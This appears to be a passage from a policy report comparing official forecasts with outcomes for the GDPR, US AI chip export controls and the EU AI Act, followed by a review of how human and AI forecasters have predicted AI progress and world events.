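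These effects are hard to predict partly because they rarely result from one rule alone. If fewer companies enter an industry, the cause may be any of a dozen regulations, or interest rates. Analysts also have to guess what would have happened without a rule, and they can be badly wrong, as OSHA was about its repealed rule on strain injuries. OSHA had forecast that the rule would reduce these injuries from 647,344 a year to 517,344 over ten years. With no rule in force, they had fallen to 435,180 by 2003. The White House suggested that the rule would have been counterproductive, but the figures show only that OSHA misjudged how injuries would change without it.

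Agencies also have little reason to compare their forecasts with the results. No general law requires it, and it takes staff time and may embarrass them. The White House believed that most major rules had never been checked this way, and its 47 cases were fewer than a tenth of those issued in the period. Many rules have no forecast to check. According to the Mercatus Center's *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, published federal rules rarely include quantified costs or benefits. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that formal assessments of new technologies and environmental projects have rarely informed decisions in advance and have often become a formality.

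Mattis admitted that his own command had made a similar mistake by letting some concepts gain influence before experience or experiments had proved them. But officers had at least tried those concepts in recent wars, whereas officials who forecast that a rule will not harm innovation have hardly any record to consult.

### Europe's data protection regulation

The nearest digital precedent for AI rules is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how companies collect and use personal data since May 2018. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) forecast its effects. Companies then had to deal with 27 national laws, which cost them about €3 billion a year in unnecessary paperwork. The Commission estimated that a single law would save about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs alone. It also estimated that the data protection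 officers larger companies would have to appoint would cost €320 million a year. In the longer term, it said, high standards could make European businesses world leaders in privacy technology, "drawing business, jobs and capital to the European Union".

The British government disputed the Commission's estimates at once. The Ministry of Justice estimated that data protection officers would cost £147 million a year in the UK alone, more than half of the Commission's figure for the whole EU. Out-Law's *Data protection reforms underestimate costs for business, says Government* reports the ministry's complaint that the Commission had not costed several other measures, including the right to have personal data deleted. By November 2012 the ministry was arguing that the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits, according to Hunton's *UK concerned about economic impact of European data protection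 reform proposals*. The ministry was preparing to negotiate for lighter rules, so it had reasons to find high costs. Neither estimate for the officers applies to the final law, because negotiators dropped the rule that every company with more than 250 employees had to appoint one.

Officials had also considered side effects. The European Parliament's *Data Protection Review* (2012) was a rapid study of how the proposal might affect innovation and competitiveness. But the Commission's plan for monitoring the law covered the use of its new instruments, the resources of national authorities, sanctions, the cost of compliance and public confidence. The plan did not mention new products, market concentration or investment, so academic economists did most of the research on those.

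Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They argue that this matters even if most of the missing apps would have failed, because nobody can tell beforehand which new app will become popular. The comparison is weak because developers everywhere sell through the same store, which left no unaffected group. The estimate therefore depends heavily on timing, and Google was also changing its own rules for apps in those years. Some of the apps that left may have depended on the kind of data collection the law was meant to stop, and the study does not put a value on the privacy users gained.

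Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Regulators would have hoped for this direct result, since each vendor may collect personal data. But websites tended to keep the biggest vendors, including Google's and Facebook's, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, though the GDPR's effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. A forecaster who predicted more concentration would have been right about the direction, but could have looked right or wrong about the size depending on the month.

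Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. EU companies made about 18% fewer deals with investors, relative to the American ones, and raised about 40% less per deal on average. The Commission had hoped the law would attract capital, but it was writing about the long term, and the study covers only the first few months. Some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law. If others moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

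None of these studies tests the Commission's €2.3 billion paperwork estimate, which could have been exactly right while the law's larger effects were on apps, advertising markets and investors.

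## Forecast and outcome in two AI policies

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in April 2021 the European Commission published a forecast of its AI Act's effects. Both governments put their expectations in writing, so those expectations can be checked. There are four years of effects from the chip controls to examine. The AI Act's main original duties have not started yet, but the forecast for them has long been out of date.

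### What the chip controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Its officials wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that they wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers, for purposes such as designing nuclear weapons, modernising its army and watching its citizens.

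Selling the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers now required a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The rule also covered the machines that make such chips and Americans who might help run them. The limits on machines were meant to slow the growth of China's own chip production, the factor that decided the outcome in the hypothetical chip-ban model.

A year later the bureau revised the rule, keeping its aim but extending the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies with a Chinese parent, because chips could reach China through either. Officials wrote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that they had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with ordinary trade.

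In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which applied worldwide. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule capped chip exports to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. Officials wanted AI to spread, but only through data centres they considered secure.

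### What people warned about

The bureau issued the 2022 rule before asking for comments, because it thought the matter was urgent. It then received 43 comments and answered them in the 2023 revision, so the revision is an unusually good record of what people expected.

Some companies had wanted more notice. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It also agreed with a commenter who expected people to evade the controls.

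Most of the other warnings concerned how China would respond. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. Another commenter expected China to develop its own advanced chips if it needed them, though more slowly and at significant cost. Others predicted that China would retaliate with trade restrictions or flood the world with cheap chips of older designs. The bureau admitted that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap and promised to watch for it. It thought the risk was manageable because it had picked items that China needed but did not make.

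Trade lawyers at ArentFox Schiff were blunter, writing in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) that they expected the rule to damage China's chip and supercomputer industries, disrupt American and other sellers, and cause "total chaos for a while".

These predictions were sensible, and most came true in some form. But neither the commenters nor the bureau, in its replies, said how large the effects would be or when they would occur. Many of the commenters sold chips or equipment to China, so they had a reason to emphasise the drawbacks. They also wrote after the rule had taken effect, and the commenter who said it had given Chinese materials suppliers a significant boost was describing something that had apparently already happened.

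### Redesigned chips, stockpiles and smuggling

Under the 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A company could therefore avoid the requirement by getting a chip under whichever limit was easier to meet. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's AI chips, was the first to react. It cut the data speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and was offering the result to China as the A800 about a month after the rule came out.

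The bureau took a year to respond. It then dropped the data-speed test, the National Law Review (2023) reported. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. The H20 had only about 15% of the rated processing performance of Nvidia's H100, but its memory was faster, which helps a model generate answers.

The gap between the two rules also gave Chinese companies time to stock up. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the biggest Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery the next year. Chinese chipmakers stocked up on the machines they use to make chips. At ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the most important of these machines, China's share of sales of new systems rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in early 2024. So the bureau had been right about stockpiling. It had prevented one rush by acting without notice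 in 2022, but buyers could see that more rules were coming and stocked up before those.

The bureau was also right that people would evade the controls, but it is still unclear how many chips got through. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis now have a much higher total for all years, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling, so that would be about a million chips of that generation, or fewer if many were newer chips that use more power. If regulators cannot measure smuggling to within a factor of ten afterwards, they could not have accurately forecast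 its size.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally. The controls applied to shipments of chips, so a Chinese lab could rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route only on 19 November 2026, four years after the first rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on.

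Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the new threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company can still rent about 760 of them. The bureau had learned something from the A800 and clearly expected companies to split their orders, because it adds up the computing power across data centres that work as one. But it also exempted the recommendation systems of shops and social networks, which the same companies run on the same chips, so that exemption is an obvious place to look for the next workaround.

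SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It thinks Chinese labs may bring their training home and run the finished models abroad. It is too early to know whether they will, because data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off. Congress is still arguing about the older problem of chip diversion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore to find out whether officials mishandled it.

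### Chinese chips and DeepSeek

Chinese chip output is the only side effect for which an official gave a numerical forecast. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The market research firm IDC later estimated that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025 and that all Chinese companies together shipped about 1.65 million, or 41% of a market of roughly 4 million.

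Kessler's estimate was probably better than that comparison suggests. IDC also counted weaker chips, and Huawei had stockpiled parts that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had made for an intermediary before noticing where they were going. Chips that Huawei assembled from that stock are weak evidence of what China's own factories can do. Even so, an official with access to secret intelligence may have been off by a factor of four in forecasting the current year.

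DeepSeek's cheap and powerful models surprised more people. The company had trained its base model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, another chip with a reduced data speed that was legal to sell to China until the 2023 rule. In its technical report, DeepSeek describes setting aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips. This was a direct response to the speed limit that Nvidia had built in to satisfy the regulators. The first-order effect was a slower chip, the second-order effect was software that compensated for it, and the third-order effect was a model good enough to make people question the controls.

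But the controls explain only part of DeepSeek's efficiency. Every lab wants to train models more cheaply, and American labs with plenty of chips have also found large savings. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, did not think the controls had helped. He told an interviewer in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips.

One commenter on the 2022 rule had come close to predicting this, expecting mounting pressure on China to stay at the frontier of AI and thinking that it might explore every viable path. The prediction was correct, but an official would have struggled to act on it.

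### The diffusion rule and the changing licences

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule, but they never had to. By then Donald Trump was president, and both the chip industry and friendly governments had protested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes how the bureau told its enforcement officials that May not to enforce the rule. The bureau promised to withdraw it formally and write a replacement, and did both 18 months later in the remote-access rule. The five countries that now need licences had all been subject to the caps, so Trump's officials restored part of what they had dropped.

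We therefore can't know how good the forecasts behind the diffusion rule were. As with the American rule on strain injuries, the estimates mattered less than whether the rule would survive a change of president.

The licences for Nvidia to sell chips to China were no easier to predict. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same rated processing performance as the H100 and is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, which the administration had blocked eight months earlier.

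The United States had issued licences, but Beijing then restricted purchases. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing reportedly began preparing to allow some purchases only that month. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

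Nvidia's first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was granting import licences case by case. The US had apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that these are meant for Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

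None of the commenters above warned of this. They all assumed that China would want American chips and that the only question was whether it could have them. But by 2026 China had its own industry to protect, and its government could not rule out Washington cutting off the supply again. The American reversals had made American chips risky to depend on, and lifting a restriction does not necessarily undo such effects.

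Nvidia has, at least for now, lost the Chinese market, which used to provide between a fifth and a quarter of its data-centre revenue. Its forecast for the current quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But the controls have not crippled American chipmakers, contrary to what some people expected. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It could presumably have earned more with access to China, though not much more if it was already selling nearly every chip it could get made.

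### Which parts were foreseen

The table compares each effect with what the bureau and its commenters wrote in the 2022 and 2023 documents. "Direction" means whether they could tell if the effect would help or hurt the aim of the controls.

| Effect | Occurrence | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, before each new rule |
| Smuggling and other evasion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
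| Chinese substitutes | Yes | Yes | No | Only that they would come slowly |
| Chinese retaliation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Efficient models | Vaguely | Vaguely | No | No |
| Washington loosening its own rules | No | No | No | No |
| Beijing limiting purchases | No | No | No | No |

China retaliated in several ways. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American company, and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington announced another round of chip controls. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in products from cars to missiles. A commenter correctly warned in 2022 that the controls could boomerang, but an American official could not have learned from that warning which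 metals to stockpile.

The "yes" entries are all predictable because buyers facing a shortage nearly always stock up before a ban, smuggle what they cannot buy, and make what they cannot import. These forecasts work like Grieco's about bombing Iran. The two "no" rows concern decisions that a few political leaders made, partly in response to one another. The bureau had promised to keep adjusting the controls, but it seems to have expected to tighten them.

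### Two readings of the same record

Supporters think the controls are holding China back. They can point to Liang's complaint and to Beijing's decision to let in some H200s because China was short of chips for training. Chinese labs also rent chips abroad and pay smugglers' prices, which they would have little reason to do if the controls weren't hurting them.

Critics think the controls are speeding up China's self-sufficiency. Chinese companies used to buy Nvidia's chips because they were better and most AI software was written for them. On this view, the controls forced those companies to try Huawei's chips, and their orders paid for the next generation. Beijing had been trying for years to find such customers for Chinese chipmakers.

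The rising share of Chinese chips in the Chinese market is a poor measure of either side's claim, though both sides cite it. If Nvidia had sold nothing in China in 2025 and nobody had replaced its chips, the Chinese share would have risen from 41% to around 90% without any more Chinese chips being sold. The supporters' claim depends on the total amount of computing power China has, and the critics' claim on how much of it China makes. Each amount has to be compared with what it would have been without the controls, which nobody observed.

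The estimated effect of the export controls depends on what would have happened without them. China installed about 4 million AI chips in 2025, of which it made 1.65 million. If it would otherwise have installed 6 million and made 1 million, the controls cut its supply by a third and raised its own production by 65%, so both sides are right. If it would have installed 4.5 million and made 1.6 million, the controls cut its supply by only a ninth and did almost nothing for Chinese chipmakers, so both sides are exaggerating. The 2025 figures are consistent with both hypothetical scenarios. Chip counts also don't reflect quality, and the chips sold to China without the controls would have been much better.

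China would have built up its chip industry without the export controls, since it set up a large state fund for the industry in 2014 and published ambitious targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. It also came to dominate batteries and solar panels without being cut off from foreign supplies. Both facts make it less likely that the controls caused most of Huawei's growth. But China had subsidised chips for years before 2022 and its internet companies still preferred Nvidia's, so subsidies alone had not been enough to make them switch.

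The two readings also cover different periods. The controls could leave China with less computing power in 2026 but more in 2035 than it would otherwise have had. The same happened to the banned state in the invented model when its output grew fast enough. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years will care mostly about 2026. Disagreement about the pace of AI probably separates the two camps more than any figure about chips does, and another year of data on Huawei will not settle it.

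### What the Commission expected from the AI Act

The European Commission's forecast was far more precise than anything the bureau wrote. Its proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value, and that checks on compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. It expected compliance to cost between €100 million and €500 million across the EU by 2025.

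The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, estimated that the law would cost the European economy much more, €31 billion over five years.

Neither estimate can be checked, because those five years have passed and companies still do not have to meet the high-risk requirements. In 2025 companies spent nothing on complying with them, apart from whatever they spent on preparing. The Commission was wrong about when the requirements would apply, but it could still turn out to be right about the cost per system.

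An early test of the Commission's 5% to 15% range came in 2023, when the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems under the draft law. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in that sample was therefore between 18% and 58%, which is above the Commission's range. The sample was not random, and lawmakers later narrowed the high-risk category, but the unclear cases are also a problem in themselves. A company that doesn't know whether a rule applies to it may hire lawyers, comply needlessly or drop the product, and the Commission's cost per system covers none of these.

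### The models that were missing

A law that sorts AI by use has trouble with a model that people can use for almost anything. The 2021 proposal contained no duties for the makers of such general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier. The Commission had expected the technology to change, so the proposal let it update the lists of AI techniques and high-risk uses. But it had not prepared for a change that made a list of uses the wrong basis for the law.

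Member state governments began to discuss general-purpose AI later in 2021, and included it in the position they adopted in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added its own duties for "foundation models" in June 2023, and that December negotiators settled on two levels of duties. All makers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious dangers, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

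The impact assessment analysed the Commission's proposal, so it did not cover the duties for the leading AI labs, which lawmakers added later. Even a careful forecast of a draft's effects can miss the effects of the final law, because legislators can amend the draft before passing it.

### How many models cross the line

When negotiators set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the Commission expected it to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the day. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation is used to train AI models, had identified more than 30 models above it.

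The direction of that growth was easy to foresee. Labs were using more computation every year, so any fixed line was bound to cover more models over time. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models would be above the line by the end of 2028. The count rose from two models in December 2023 to 30 in June 2025, or about 1.6 a month. At that rate it would reach about 95 by the end of 2028, just below their range, but they expected the rate to rise.

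These counts are based on outside estimates because labs rarely publish the figure. A growing count is not necessarily a failure, since if a model as capable as GPT-4 is dangerous, it is still dangerous when 100 companies have one. But the label was meant for the few models with exceptional capabilities, and the capabilities of a 2023 frontier model are no longer exceptional in 2026.

The opposite problem is a powerful model that falls below the threshold. In September 2024, six weeks after the law came into force, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The computation for reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. The computation a model uses while answering does not count, though it can replace much of the training. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson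 of Epoch AI had estimated in July 2023 that a developer could cut training computation to about a tenth without losing performance by using ten to a hundred times as much computation on each answer. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, about what GPT-4 took, and stay well below the threshold.

"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" was published in July 2023, five months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. So at least two people had foreseen that a model trained below such a threshold could match one above it by using more compute when it runs, and they had roughly estimated how large the effect could be. Nobody could have known whether labs would find a reliable way to do this, or how soon. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the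 threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are similar to those of models above it.

The labs moved towards reasoning models because the models were better, so the move was not a cascading effect of the AI Act. A forecaster who studied only how companies would react to the law could have predicted those reactions very well and still missed the change that weakened the law most.

### The postponement

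The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards that set out in detail how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

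On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates, and on that timetable the position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Commission's power to fine the makers of those models | 2 August 2026 | In force |
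| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Not yet due |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The duties that lawmakers added late, without the benefit of the 2021 assessment, now apply, while those the Commission spent years analysing do not yet. The Commission could have foreseen some delay, because standards for a new field often take longer than planned. But in July 2025 it wrongly forecast its own behaviour only four months ahead. It may have been trying to keep companies working towards the deadline rather than making a sincere prediction, which is another reason to be careful with official forecasts.

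### Where the two cases agree and differ

In both cases officials predicted companies' responses reasonably well but governments' actions badly. The bureau foresaw stockpiling and evasion, but not that the next president would drop one rule and allow sales to China of better chips than the last rule had permitted. The Commission estimated a plausible cost per system, but did not foresee that lawmakers would add new duties or that it would postpone the old ones itself. When regulators trace a chain of effects, they tend to assume that government policy will not change. They would do better to account for how they and other parts of government might respond.

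Both governments also relied on technical thresholds that a single development undermined. The bureau's limits on chips and the EU's limit on training both assumed that a model's power comes mainly from a very large training run. Labs then learned to get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer as it answers. Neither rule caused this development, which made the H20's fast memory more valuable and the 10²⁵ threshold less informative.

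The cases differ most in who was responding to the rules. China's government wants the American controls to fail, and it has the money to keep working against them after each new rule. European companies mostly wanted a later date and clearer instructions. Their reaction was easier for regulators to accommodate, and they got much of what they asked for through a letter.

The two policies also differ in how quickly mistakes can be corrected. The bureau can change a rule overnight and has done so repeatedly, so a mistake like the data-speed test lasted only a year. But people don't trust the current version to last, and that distrust now affects what Chinese buyers do. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, which gave companies plenty of warning, but the technology changed in the meantime.

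Researchers have four years of outcomes from the chip controls but cannot observe what would have happened without them. The high-risk duties do not apply in Europe until December 2027, so the Commission could still collect a baseline. It could measure now how often hiring and lending software treats people unfairly and what companies spend on checking it, then compare those figures with the ones from 2029. The American bureau can no longer collect such a baseline for the chip controls.

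## Can forecasters and AI simulations do better?

Officials in Washington and Brussels foresaw many of the reactions to their AI rules, but rarely their size or timing. Some people think better tools would fix this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues for AI forecasters. Until recently, an official who wanted a first-rate forecast had two options. One was to hire a team of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. The other was to hope that a prediction market, where people bet on events, covered the question. An AI system can forecast any question immediately.

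Others want to simulate the reactions. Anadyr Horizon, an American start-up, has built software called North Star that simulates how world leaders might respond to moves such as sanctions or a blockade. Such software could in principle simulate a chip export control thousands of times and count how often the rival government retaliates.

### How forecasters did on AI itself

Foreseeing the effects of an AI rule requires foreseeing AI progress, since a rule written for one generation of models will also apply to the next. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and expecting their six-month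 predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecaster | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
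| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, but both were far too low. He says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also says he misread the scale. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

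Forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, and Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters still put the chance for 2026 at 5% that summer.

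The record is better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also nearly right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. These forecasts covered a single year, so a wrong guess about the trend had less time to grow than it would over several.

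Nearly everyone, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Naam's comparison is consistent with this. Even when he matched the models, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. So forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests but have been roughly right about its economic effects so far. A regulator of hiring software needs forecasts of economic effects, while one worried about AI-designed weapons needs forecasts of what AI can do.

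### A trend that broke the wrong way

Pretraining loss, the measure that Altman and Brockman want to limit, shows how badly a smooth trend can mislead. Researchers had expected it to fall more and more slowly. In the standard scaling laws, loss $L$ depends on training computation $C$ roughly as

$$L = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $L_\infty$ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never perfectly predictable, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same proportion every year. If that proportion were a fifth, a fall of 0.10 in one year would be followed by a fall of 0.08 in the next.

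At OpenAI, by contrast, pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

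Pachocki expects transformative capabilities to begin when loss reaches 0.70. From November's 0.732, that would take about two and a half months at the new rate and about 17 months at the old one. A planner who drew up a timetable in January 2026 would have been wrong by more than a year about when loss would reach 0.70, the most important date in the timetable.

People disagree about what caused the break. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI caught up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, because it fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. In that case the steep stretch should end when the backlog runs out, and forecasters who extend it will overshoot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz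 doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers, who suggested on 5 December that the broad capability indices may not have sped up to match progress on loss because models differ in how well they use extra output. Until someone settles the question, even a perfect forecast of loss would be an uncertain guide to what the models can do.

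### AI forecasters against skilled humans

AI systems may do better than the people Todd scored. The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which for $N$ yes-or-no questions is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, converts this into an index from 0 to 100, on which the 50% answer earns 50 and a perfect forecaster 100.

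ForecastBench has two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, for example whether a figure will be higher in a month. Market questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events. In spring 2026, superforecasters still led AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In Brier scores, where lower is better, that was about 0.039 against 0.059.

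The gap then closed quickly. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's overall result, so the data do not show a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimates statistically how they would have done on this year's questions.

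The institute had also forecast this result fairly accurately. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and projected parity on dataset questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November. In each case, parity came slightly earlier than projected.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct test in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of the ten best bots, as a team, against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

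| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual people are still ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, for the first time this September (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote a year ago that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He reverses that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

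Some of the AI models' apparent skill may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for many questions, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen (1 would be a perfect correlation). Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in this objection, but *The copier line* supports it with far more data. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price they had been given, and none reliably beat it.

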